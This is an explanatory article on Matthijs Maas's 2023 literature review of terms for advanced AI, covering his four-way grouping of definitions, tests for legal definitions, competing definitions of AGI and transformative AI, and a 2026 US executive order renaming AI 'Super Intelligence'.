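# Matthijs Maas's literature review of concepts in advanced AI governance

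## What the report is and how it judges terms

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* is a literature review of the terms that researchers, companies and lawmakers use for powerful artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas wrote it, and the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation since renamed the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), published it in October 2023. Maas collects 101 definitions of 69 terms, among them "artificial general intelligence", "transformative AI" and "frontier AI". He sorts the definitions into four groups and assesses how useful each group is to people who study AI and those who write rules for it. His umbrella term for all of them is "advanced AI", which covers systems that are highly capable or could change society greatly, whatever their design.

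When Maas wrote, some of these terms were already used in law and diplomacy. "General-purpose AI" was a central category in the European Union's AI Act, and the British government had focused its 2023 AI Safety Summit on "frontier AI". Yet people often used such terms interchangeably, alongside older ones like "strong AI" that had never had settled meanings either.

### Origin, aims and limits

Maas works mainly on international law and institutions. LawAI lists him as a senior research fellow who has a doctorate in law from the University of Copenhagen and previously worked in security think tanks and diplomacy. It also lists a later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). In 2022 he posted parts of a draft on strategic perspectives in long-term AI governance to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about extreme risks from AI share early work. He wrote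 there that the field had no settled terms for the technology or for itself, and pointed readers to an appendix of competing definitions.

By 2023 he had a separate draft, "Disentangling definitions in transformative AI governance". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide posted on the same forum that year, lists the draft as forthcoming, and Maas linked to it in the comments. The finished review was the third of four AI Foundations Reports, between a review of AI metaphors and a survey of research on governing advanced AI. LawAI's list of the series dates it to October 2023. Maas announced it on the forum on 28 November, along with the reports on either side of it.

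Between draft and publication, the title changed from "transformative AI" to "advanced AI". According to the forum guide, "advanced AI" is neutral and free of jargon, but anyone who uses it has to specify which systems count as advanced. This looseness is useful to Maas because he wants a label broad enough to cover conflicting terms. He includes terms that many researchers consider outdated or vague, on the grounds that contested terms most need clarification and that a clear account may also show when a term should be abandoned.

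Maas endorses no single term. He argues that engineers, social scientists and regulators need different things from a definition, and that the point of comparing definitions is to understand where people disagree. He also calls the review a snapshot of a fast-moving debate, in which many terms were new and might not last.

Maas deliberately leaves out terms for the kinds of AI that somebody thinks people should build, such as "trustworthy AI", "human-centered AI" and "aligned AI". He does so because only some of these terms arose in discussions of especially capable systems, and he says a fuller treatment would be valuable future work. The exclusion is a little arbitrary, because "friendly AI", which he also leaves out, did arise in discussions of machines far more capable than people.

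### Four groups and three purposes

Maas adapted his grouping from Jonas Schuett, another legal scholar, who had sorted legal definitions of AI by whether they target AI as such, a technique, an application or a capability. Maas's version sorts definitions by the feature of advanced AI they pick out.

| Group | Maas's label | What the definition picks out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Essence-based | What the system is like: mind-like, autonomous, general, human-like | "Strong AI": a suitably programmed computer that really is a mind |
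| Pathway | Development-based | How people build the system | "Seed AI": an AI designed to understand and repeatedly improve itself |
| Impact | Sociotechnical-change-based | What the technology does to society as a whole | "General-purpose technology": AI with effects as broad and deep as those of electricity |
| Capability | Risk-based | Particular abilities that could cause or enable extreme effects | "PASTA": AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress |

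The scheme sorts definitions, so one term can appear in more than one group. "Frontier model" is a pathway term when someone defines it by the computing power used to train it, and a capability term when someone defines it by what the model can do. "Machine superintelligence" appears under both form and impact with the same definition, because that definition requires both an intellect far beyond the human and revolutionary economic change. People who use the same term can therefore disagree about what would count as evidence that the thing exists. For a frontier model, one person would look at a training log and another at test results.

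Some terms fit poorly into Maas's groups. Schuett had a category for applications and Maas does not, so the EU's "high-risk AI system" has no obvious place. The EU definition that Maas quotes depends largely on whether a system serves as a safety component of a regulated product, which is a fact about how people use the system, yet Maas files the term under capabilities. The capability group is also the most mixed of the four. It spans eight domains, from law to military strategy, and some of its entries name situations in the world instead of kinds of AI. "Value lock-in" is an event after which one set of values persists for a very long time, and "stable totalitarianism" is a form of rule. Such terms belong in a survey of what the field discusses, but a legislator could not use them to say which systems a statute covers.

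Which group is best depends, for Maas, on why anyone wants a definition. He distinguishes three purposes.

- **To build AI.** Researchers and their funders need to agree on which techniques belong to the field, what its long-range goal is and which steps lead there. Form and pathway definitions suit this purpose, since both look at the technology from the inside.
- **To study AI.** Someone who wants to know what AI does to economies, armies or elections looks at it from the outside, as a system that includes its developers, its data and the labour behind it. Impact and capability definitions fit better here.
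- **To regulate AI.** A legislator needs a usable handle. In principle any of the four groups might supply one, and a rule about a specific technique could well use a pathway definition. In practice, Maas thinks, impact or capability definitions usually work better.

The last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with what he writes later. When he discusses impact definitions in detail, he warns that people may not be able to tell whether AI has transformed society until it has spread through the economy. A duty that took effect only then would come too late. He eventually reaches a narrower conclusion, that the capability group is perhaps the most promising ground for regulation, but that many of its terms still need work before a drafter could use them.

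### How wording shapes debate and law

Maas spends much of his first part arguing that the choice of words has consequences. A term can shape a debate well before anyone drafts a bill. Even a definition that sounds neutral treats some feature of the technology as the important one, and that choice suggests what the problem is.

In one of the two studies Maas cites, Murdick and others found that the definition of "AI research" affects which academic or industrial measures analysts use to compare countries and laboratories, and therefore which country seems to be ahead. For example, a count that includes every paper applying machine learning to crop yields can rank countries differently from a count limited to new learning algorithms. An analyst's choice of search query may therefore lead a government to believe it is losing a race and to act on that belief.

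In the other study, Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and examined policy documents. Researchers tended to favour definitions based on what a system does technically and how, while policymakers more often used definitions based on human-like performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the policymakers' definitions could tilt policy towards future threats, because comparisons with human thought fit hypothetical machines better than they fit software already in use.

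Both findings concern how people define and measure AI. Neither is direct evidence that a definition changed a law, and the tilt that Krafft and colleagues describe is a conjecture. Maas's companion report, *AI is like…*, offers better evidence that wording alone can move opinion. It collects 55 analogies for AI and traces five routes by which such comparisons influence policy. It also includes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, although a smaller majority of the "virus" group still favored law and order. A word like "frontier" can probably also shift opinion on its own, but not reverse it.

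A definition in a statute has a much more direct effect, because it fixes what the law covers and what an agency has the power to enforce. Drafters can use a definition to clarify the limits of an ordinary word, extend the word to things it would not normally include, make exceptions to it, or do several of these at once. Maas adds that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not understand "frontier AI" or "transformative AI" as experts do. A dictionary entry for "frontier" mentions borders and the limits of knowledge, but not a threshold for computing power. Misreading is most likely where a law uses such a term without defining it, but a definition does not remove the risk, because courts must also interpret the words in the definition, such as "capable", "general" or "severe".

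This point has become more important in the United States since Maas wrote. Under Chevron deference, a doctrine from 1984, federal courts accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) illustrates the doctrine with a dispute over motors. The Department of Energy, which had authority over "small electric motors", set standards for motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standards. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended this deference, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion to define a term, and the LawAI post gives the example of a statute that lets the Department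 of Commerce decide what "frontier model" means. When a statute has no such clause, its wording matters more than it did in 2023.

A badly scoped legal definition can also cause trouble well beyond the bill where it began. In Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), Garcia and Tursman point out that lawmakers reuse definitions throughout the drafting process and that the results carry over into enforcement. The problem extends to common terms. The AI Act places distinct duties on providers and deployers of "AI models" and "AI systems", but Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and technical documents and concluded that both terms still lack clear and consistent definitions.

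### Tests for a legal definition

Maas takes his main tests for a good definition from Schuett's article *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, which LawAI lists under the name Jonas Freund and the date August 2021. Schuett says a legal definition should not be overinclusive (covering things the rule ought to leave alone) or underinclusive (missing things the rule ought to cover), and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible.

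To see how the tests work, suppose a legislature worried about catastrophic misuse regulates "any AI system that can do most human jobs". The phrase is understandable. It is underinclusive, because a system that could help design a pathogen but could not keep accounts or teach a class would not be covered. It could also be overinclusive if it covered a competent AI office assistant with strong safeguards. "Most" and "jobs" are imprecise, and testing a system against hundreds of occupations is hardly practicable. The phrase is fairly flexible, since it refers to no particular technique and would still apply if engineers changed how they build AI.

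Maas also adopts others' proposal that a developer or regulator should be able to tell whether a model falls under the definition before its release, and ideally before anyone builds it. A definition can be quite precise and still fail this test. For example, "a model that has caused a billion dollars of damage" is useless for deciding who must take precautions, because it identifies a model only after the damage is done.

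Maas concedes that the list of tests is contested and probably incomplete, and that the tests can conflict. With a fixed number, such as a threshold for computing power, developers know in advance whether a rule covers them, but the number becomes outdated as the technology changes. A phrase like "dangerous capabilities" stays relevant longer but leaves developers unsure what counts. Lawmakers also have to choose terms early, when they know least about a technology, and a wrong term is hard to replace once a legal regime depends on it. Scholars of technology call this timing problem the Collingridge dilemma. Maas uses the phrase "governance misspecification" for the failure that can follow, when a rule's term does not match its purpose.

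### The pathway group

Pathway definitions are worth examining closely against these tests because they come nearest to what engineers do. Goertzel and Pennachin described four approaches to building general AI, Hannas and others extended the list to five, and Maas distinguishes eleven.

| Pathway | The idea | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| First principles | New insights in mathematics, algorithms or software, with or without any likeness to human thought | De novo AGI |
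| Scaling | Existing methods with ever more computing power and data | Prosaic AGI; frontier model (by computing power) |
| Evolutionary | Algorithms that compete, in imitation of natural selection | AGI from evolution |
| Reward-based | Systems that learn from simple rewards in rich environments | Powerful deep learning models |
| Bootstrapping | A modest core system that improves itself again and again | Seed AI |
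| Neuro-inspired | Designs that borrow from the workings of the brain | NeuroAI; brain-like AGI; neuromorphic AGI |
| Neuro-emulated | A detailed digital simulation of a brain | Whole-brain emulation |
| Neuro-integrationist | Human and digital cognition joined together | Brain-computer interface |
| Embodiment | A robot body through which the system learns from the world | Embodied agent |
| Modular | Separately tested parts for perception, reasoning and so on | No settled term |
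| Hybrid | Neural networks combined with other methods, such as symbolic reasoning | Hybrid AI |

Maas cautions that researchers dispute whether many of these routes would work, that some of the terms, such as "seed AI", are unfamiliar to most people who work in machine learning, and that laboratories mix approaches. His definition of "powerful deep learning models" also combines approaches. It describes one large neural network that learns many tasks from human feedback and other measures of performance, so it fits the scaling row about as well as the reward-based row where he puts it.

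The group has two advantages. It ties discussion to existing research programmes, whereas definitions based on form can lead to arguments about the nature of mind. It also lets a regulator target the techniques that cause a given problem, since methods have differed in safety, robustness and interpretability. Maas thinks the second advantage had already shrunk by 2023, because scaling had produced systems so versatile that problems no longer divided as neatly by technique.

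The first advantage is also smaller than it looks, because many of the terms in the table contain "AGI". For example, "de novo AGI" means AGI that someone builds from the ground up. Such a definition specifies how AGI is reached but relies on the form group to define AGI itself, so it inherits all the disputes about what AGI is.

A pathway term strongly influences which questions people ask. If they expect advanced AI to come from brain-computer interfaces, the pressing questions concern consent, privacy and employers who monitor their workers' brains. If they expect it to come from robots that learn through their bodies, the older questions of robot law arise. If they expect it to come from continued scaling, they focus on monitoring and controlling computing power, as much of the governance field was doing by the time of the review.

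Maas calls pathway definitions brittle because they make a rule depend on a forecast of how advanced AI will be developed. Some early work on governing advanced AI assumed systems built from first principles, self-improving seeds or emulated brains, and attention moved to scaling only after large language models had succeeded. A law based on the earlier expectations would not have covered those models. Maas therefore considers these definitions valuable for technical research but less suitable for regulation. A rule based on scaling could fail in the same way. If advanced AI still needs a scientific breakthrough, he notes, a small team without a large computing budget might suddenly produce a very powerful system, and a threshold for computing power would not cover it.

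## Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known term in Maas's form group and one of the least settled. It roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. In the appendix to the LawAI report, Maas lists twenty definitions of AGI under form and three more under impact. These definitions all describe AGI as general but differ on most other points.

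### How definitions of AGI differ

Some definitions require a system to handle "a wide range" of tasks and others "any intellectual task". Some count only cognitive work, so a system that writes excellent software but cannot repair a pipe could qualify. Some require AI to match human performance and others to exceed it, usually without specifying which people. One definition describes an agent that understands the world far more accurately than a human does, at least in domains that matter for competing over resources, and hardly mentions the range of tasks it can do.

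| Definition in Maas's appendix | Range of tasks | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| "systems that exhibit the broad range of general intelligence found in humans" | Broad, with no figure given | Human-like |
| Systems that "achieve or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks" | Wide, but cognitive only | At least human |
| "AI that is capable of solving almost all tasks that humans can solve" | Almost all | Able to solve the task |
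| An autonomous agent able to do "essentially anything a human can do" | Essentially all | No slower than a human, and self-directed |
| "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Most work of economic value | Better than human |

The last definition is OpenAI's. Maas classifies it under impact, apart from the others, as an "economic competitiveness" definition, presumably because a machine that outperformed people at most valuable work would upend the labour market. But the definition concerns only what a system can do, so a model that met it would count as AGI even if OpenAI never released it. Of the three definitions that Maas groups under this label, only one requires society to change. OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which belongs under form instead.

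### What the term is good for

Maas sees five advantages in form definitions. Terms such as "AGI" have a long history, and the leading laboratories use them, so nobody has to popularise a new word. The public can guess what "autonomous" or "human-like" means, though Maas concedes that people may guess wrong. A rule based on form is flexible because it does not specify a technique. Several of these terms refer to future systems, so they may help lawmakers prepare instead of reacting to each new model. That benefit assumes that such systems are feasible and probably near.

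Maas's remaining argument for using the term "AGI" is that several leading companies say they are trying to build it. If the public and lawmakers use the same word, they can ask whether they want anyone to pursue that goal, whether they would prefer a different kind of AI, and what guarantees they should demand if the work goes ahead, even if they doubt that the companies will succeed. Maas thinks this scrutiny has democratic value, especially when the public might not agree with the goal.

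The argument is good, but it works only if the public knows what the company means by AGI. A company with two definitions could tell investors that AGI is close and regulators that it is far off, and each statement could be true under one of the definitions. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its goal therefore has to establish its definition first.

### Objections to the term

Maas also lists six drawbacks. People associate familiar terms with particular agendas. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, the forum guide, gives the example of AI ethics researchers who regard "AGI" as marketing hype. Terms also go in and out of fashion. "Strong AI" dominated early philosophical debates but has since faded, while the success of large language models revived "AGI".

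A third drawback is that many people regard AGI as speculative, and Maas notes that this perception can delay regulation even if it is mistaken. The opposite risk is that talk of AGI makes it sound inevitable, so that people ask only how to cope with it and no longer ask whether anyone should build it. This counts against the accountability argument, because the term can either prompt people to question whether AGI should be built or discourage them from asking. "OpenAI is trying to build AGI" describes a choice that a company could reverse, whereas "when AGI arrives" describes something no one controls. The forum guide also warns that making AGI more prominent may encourage more people to race towards it.

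Maas is more forgiving of AGI's ambiguity than many critics. He points out that people also disagree about where "the environment" begins and ends, and nobody concludes that environmental policy is meaningless. The comparison is fair when AGI names a subject. It helps less when AGI has to trigger a legal duty, because environmental statutes list substances and set limits rather than penalise a factory for affecting "the environment" in general. Maas accepts that rules based on a term as broad as AGI would probably cover too much or too little.

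General intelligence is even harder to measure. Researchers have tried to detect it with the Turing test, with school and professional exams, and with an "employment test", which a program passes if it could fully automate economically important jobs. Maas describes problems at every stage of testing. Testers apply and score tests inconsistently and report the results badly. Some scoring methods also make steady progress look like a sudden leap. For example, if a model earns a point only when every digit of a long sum is correct, it may score zero for years while getting more of the digits right. Exams designed for people raise a deeper problem, because a human who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that lawyers do, but a machine that passes may not be able to.

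Maas's last objection is that form definitions can miss what matters to the law. A system might be dangerous without being fully general, or in ways that are not human-like. A regulator who waits for "real AGI" may also wait indefinitely, because people tend to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once machines have it.

For these reasons Maas prefers two less ambitious terms from the same group, at least for policy. A "general-purpose AI system" is one that people can use for many tasks beyond those its makers specifically intended. A "foundation model" is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Both kinds of system already exist, lawmakers use both terms, and neither sets an upper limit on capability. The terms also suit an industry in which one company trains a model and others build products on it, because a law can use them to assign duties to each.

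The drawback of the term "general-purpose AI" is that it sets a low bar. According to the forum guide, it covers both GPT-4 and a hypothetical AGI. Maas suggests narrower phrases such as "highly-capable foundation model", but "highly capable" then needs its own definition, and much of the old difficulty returns.

### One model, three verdicts

Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. It is about as close as anyone has come to the employment test. Suppose a leading model succeeds on about two projects in five.

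One entry in Maas's appendix requires only that a system address "a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". The model meets that definition comfortably. (The same entry also offers a stronger sense, in which the system can perform every task a human can, and the model plainly fails that.)

The definition that requires human performance or better "across a wide range of cognitive tasks" doesn't specify how wide the range must be. It is therefore unclear whether a system that matches professionals on two projects in five, but not on the other three, meets it.

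The score does not support calling the model AGI under OpenAI's economic definition. It is below 50%, it counts ties as successes although the definition requires AI to outperform people, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely. Even a score of 90% would be open to dispute, because freelance projects are not a representative sample of the economy.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2026 essay that disagreements like this have made the term actively unhelpful. People once expected AI to improve fairly evenly, passing the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a human. The differences between definitions hardly mattered then, because a system was expected to meet all of them at about the same time. Progress has instead been "jagged", with AI far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so AI may meet one definition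 years before it meets another.

Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When AI systems were far from the cloud, the term was useful for indicating a general direction. Today's systems are inside it, meeting some definitions of AGI and falling well short of others, so the term is no longer useful in that way. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

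She recommends naming the milestone that matters and explaining why. The milestone might be AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She suggests "superintelligence" as a single word for "far beyond what we have now".

Others would keep "AGI". One adviser quoted in the forum guide uses it when discussing risks and policies that concern systems roughly beyond human general intelligence, while another avoids it because it sounds precise but isn't. A commenter on Toner's essay blamed the confusion partly on people who stretch the definition to claim success, and remembered when AGI meant a system at least as good as an average person at every human task. If the commenter is right, the remedy would be to defend that strict meaning.

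There may be some truth in this, but Maas's appendix shows that the definitions already conflicted in 2023, before the recent announcements. The term "AGI" is also confusing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regretted the company's emphasis on it because it stresses generality when people also want competence. He said GPT-3 was general, yet nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI. Toner has the stronger case on forecasts and rules. Maas's accountability argument is still a reason to use the term when discussing what a company says it is trying to do, as long as people specify which definition they mean.

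### Attempts to settle the matter

Some researchers have tried to keep AGI a useful concept by making it measurable. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, mathematical ability and storing new long-term memories. Each ability is worth up to 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%, with both scoring zero on storing long-term memories.

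The method is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because it shows where a system is weak. But it does not resolve the disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a cognitive definition and weighted every ability equally, and someone who cares about jobs or physical work has no reason to accept either choice.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a commercial reason to settle whether AGI had been reached. Their partnership gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was reached, by the economic definition. OpenAI's board was to decide when that had happened, which gave OpenAI an obvious interest in the answer. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The terms also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, so less money depended on the panel's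 decision.

### "Super intelligence" by executive order

"Superintelligence" had seemed a safer term than "AGI" because the seven definitions in Maas's appendix agree more closely than those of AGI. All describe something well beyond human ability, though they differ on how far. One compares the gap between AI and people to the gap between people and insects. OpenAI set a lower bar in a 2023 post. According to the forum guide, the post describes AI that exceeds experts in most domains and does as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The main concern in the guide was that the word would sound like science fiction.

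In September 2026 the US government gave "superintelligence" a quite different meaning. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits. Hendrix (2026) points out in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that agencies are also not to "acknowledge" the old terms where the policy applies.

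According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already covers as "artificial intelligence". That is essentially any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The definition doesn't require a system to be better than a human at anything, so it includes an agency's spam filter. Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy (Federal Register, 2025) used the same provision to define "artificial intelligence".

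Statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence", and existing regulations, contracts and grants are unchanged. But the order may lead to legal changes. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and possible amendments to existing laws.

Trump's reasons for the new term were almost entirely about connotation. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reports that he said at the United Nations on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The order adds that current systems far exceed what people imagined when the old term came into use, and that the new one better captures their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Trump also polled his followers on social media. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI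 ‘super intelligence’*, reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes in one poll favoured "super" over "superior". Walker reports that "superior" won at least one other poll. She also notes that the change came amid protests over data centres, worries about jobs and warnings from AI researchers, which Trump dismissed in the same speech.

Agencies have mostly complied. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an internal State Department cable extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records. On 13 November, when a reporter asked whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights, the homeland security secretary first corrected the reporter's wording. Some companies followed. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI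 to SpaceXSI.

But the old term, "AI", is proving hard to remove. Giella found that a State Department page describes a supply-chain initiative as the department's main effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "super intelligence" for models at or near that level. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, observed that the administration had taken over "an existing term of art". Lawyers' objections were more practical. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, warned that organisations would have to manage two vocabularies that might refer to the same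 systems in some settings but not others. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), pointed to possible conflicts with state laws and international standards, and expected the new term to spread into procurement documents.

This makes Maas's concern about judges and ordinary meaning pressing. Expert usage and the dictionary definition are fairly close, since both suggest something above the human level, but the government's definition differs from both. The order's definition can control how agencies use the term in their own documents. But if an agency uses "SI" in a contract without defining it, a judge would have to decide whether it means a hypothetical machine or nearly all the software that the statute calls AI.

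The order is also relevant to Maas's claim that words frame debate. Trump changed the name but not the definition, so any effect on public opinion would have to come from the word. He clearly expects an effect, but the reporting so far covers who has adopted the term and who has mocked it, which is weak evidence that anyone thinks differently about the technology.

The damage to communication is easier to see. Around the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the definition that federal agencies must now use, the ban would cover their spam filters, although AI researchers use the word for something that companies have yet to build.

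## Transformative AI and the names of the field

In its original sense, "transformative AI" (TAI) means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is the main term in Maas's impact group. AGI is defined by comparison with people, and TAI avoids one set of disputes about AGI by using historical events as the comparison instead. Our World in Data gives the example of an AI program that can produce an image in any style within seconds but drew a horse with five legs, a mistake no human artist would make. It is hard to say whether such a system is "human-level", but people can still ask how it affects the world.

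### How large a change

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was deciding how much priority to give to AI risk. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition. Because it left so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

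- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that later gets the credit for such a revolution.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half its wages, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker.
- It could drive the revolution itself, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be a less restrictive term than "AGI" or "superintelligence". A system that greatly sped up a few important sciences might count as transformative even if it could do little else.

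His colleague Ajeya Cotra needed a definition precise enough to use in forecasting, so in a 2020 report she defined TAI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming that people use it wherever it is profitable. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) had already found the existing definitions ambiguous about how much change they required. They proposed three levels, "narrowly transformative", "transformative" and "radically transformative", and Maas's appendix includes the upper two. Maas also wrote his own definition in 2022 and posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum.

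| Source | Term | Change required |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | TAI | A transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Cotra | TAI | Tenfold faster growth of the world economy, if people use the software wherever it pays |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | TAI | Potential for practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Radically transformative AI | The same, but extreme enough to change how people measure progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible |
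| Maas, 2022 | TAI | Extreme and practically irreversible effects on society's long-term path, including disruption on the scale of the industrial revolution, possible existential risks, or both |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone equate their highest level, "radically transformative", with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky calls that level "transformative", so a forecast of "TAI by 2040" could refer to either his level or the one they call "transformative".

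One of the six definitions of TAI in the LawAI report describes AI that can go beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence". This definition doesn't mention effects on society, so it would include an ordinary chatbot but might exclude a system capable enough to transform society.

### The growth test

Cotra's definition is the only one in the table with a number. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration would raise growth to 30%. The economy's doubling time, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years at a yearly growth rate *g*, would fall from about 23 years to 2.6. After ten years, the economy would be nearly fourteen times as large, instead of about a third larger. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described a similar fall in doubling time, from 25 years to two and a half.

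Cotra chose a factor of ten because of the industrial revolution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she put growth at roughly 0.1% a year before it and 1% after. But the same ratio has very different effects when growth starts from a higher base. An economy growing 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, roughly a lifetime, while one growing 30% a year would double four times during a child's years at school.

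Cotra's test is therefore much harder to meet than the comparison with the industrial revolution suggests. Cotra put current growth at 2 to 3% in 2022, so the test requires growth of 20 to 30%, far above world growth in 2026. If AI raised world growth from 3% to 6%, it would add about three times as many percentage points as the industrial revolution did, and the economy would double every twelve years, but the AI would still fall far short of the test.

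AI could change society profoundly without reaching this rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that much higher growth is doubtful because advanced economies already struggle to sustain 3%, but it still predicts faster scientific progress and a future radically different from the present. If that is right, AI could fail Cotra's test and still meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle standard of broad and practically irreversible change. AI might also meet that standard in a stagnant economy if a government used it to watch everyone and made itself impossible to remove. The forum guide, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, also objects that Cotra's definition seems to downplay effects other than growth, such as human extinction. Maas's 2022 definition explicitly includes them.

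A weakness of the looser standard is that someone could argue the AI of 2026 already meets it, since it requires only the potential for irreversible change. Critics would find this hard to disprove because nobody can yet know which changes people will be able to undo.

### Forecasting an impact

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Cotra for AXRP, suggested that a definition based on impact might be too vague, since it doesn't specify what the program is or does. Cotra agreed this was a drawback, but said Open Philanthropy had chosen the definition to identify what it cared about without arguing over whether AI would be a single program or whether it could love.

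To make a forecast, however, she had to describe a particular kind of system. She asked when somebody could afford to train a single model that would transform the economy if people deployed copies everywhere. She started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second and assumed the model would need about ten times as many. Her three central methods for estimating the computation needed to train a model of that size gave totals from about 10^31 to 10^38 calculations. Finally, she projected how quickly computing would become cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger.

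The report gave a 50% chance that enough computing power would be available by 2050. Two years later, Cotra had moved her median for TAI to about 2040, mainly because she had come to think AI could start the transition just by being very good at programming, which would speed up AI research itself. It would not need to learn new things as efficiently as a person. She described this as, in some sense, lowering her bar for what "transformative" means. She kept the tenfold threshold but changed her mind about which systems would reach it. A date for TAI therefore depends on a theory of how AI changes an economy as well as on progress in AI.

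### What impact definitions are good for

Maas thinks defining advanced AI by its impact has two advantages for research. People can discuss the effects of advanced AI without first settling which technique will produce it or whether it will be a single system. They can also draw on evidence about earlier technologies.

That evidence depends on the choice of precedent, and Maas warns that a historical analogy can mislead. His appendix includes "general-purpose military transformation", a term for how technologies such as electricity gradually make armies more effective through many separate innovations and higher industrial productivity. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity would plan for slow change, while someone who adopts Cotra's test would plan for an economy that doubles in under three years.

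Maas also considers these terms obscure outside academic debate. The forum guide also calls "TAI" jargon, but says this may help a writer who wants to avoid hype. The word "transformative" has the opposite problem of being too familiar. Open Philanthropy published a note explaining that it meant a far larger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". A judge who gave the word its ordinary meaning could apply a law on "transformative AI" to good accounting software.

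His most serious objection is still that the label may come too late for a law meant to prevent harm. One adviser quoted in the forum guide raises a related problem, which is that people sometimes use "TAI" for a particular system and sometimes for a state of the world. It means a product in "Who will build TAI?" and a historical period in "life after TAI". If TAI is a period, a regulator has no product to inspect and no developer to license.

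If TAI is a state of the world, whether a system qualifies also depends on facts outside the system. For example, a model that could do most office work would transform the world if governments allowed it and businesses adopted it within two years, but the same model would not if governments banned it or the company that developed it kept it for itself.

Cotra replies that she means the growth a system *could* cause if its owners sold it in a free market and people used it wherever it was profitable. She told the Future of Life Institute that developers might instead use such a system for military advantage, in which case the growth might never appear. The system would still be TAI, so ordinary growth figures cannot prove that nobody has built TAI.

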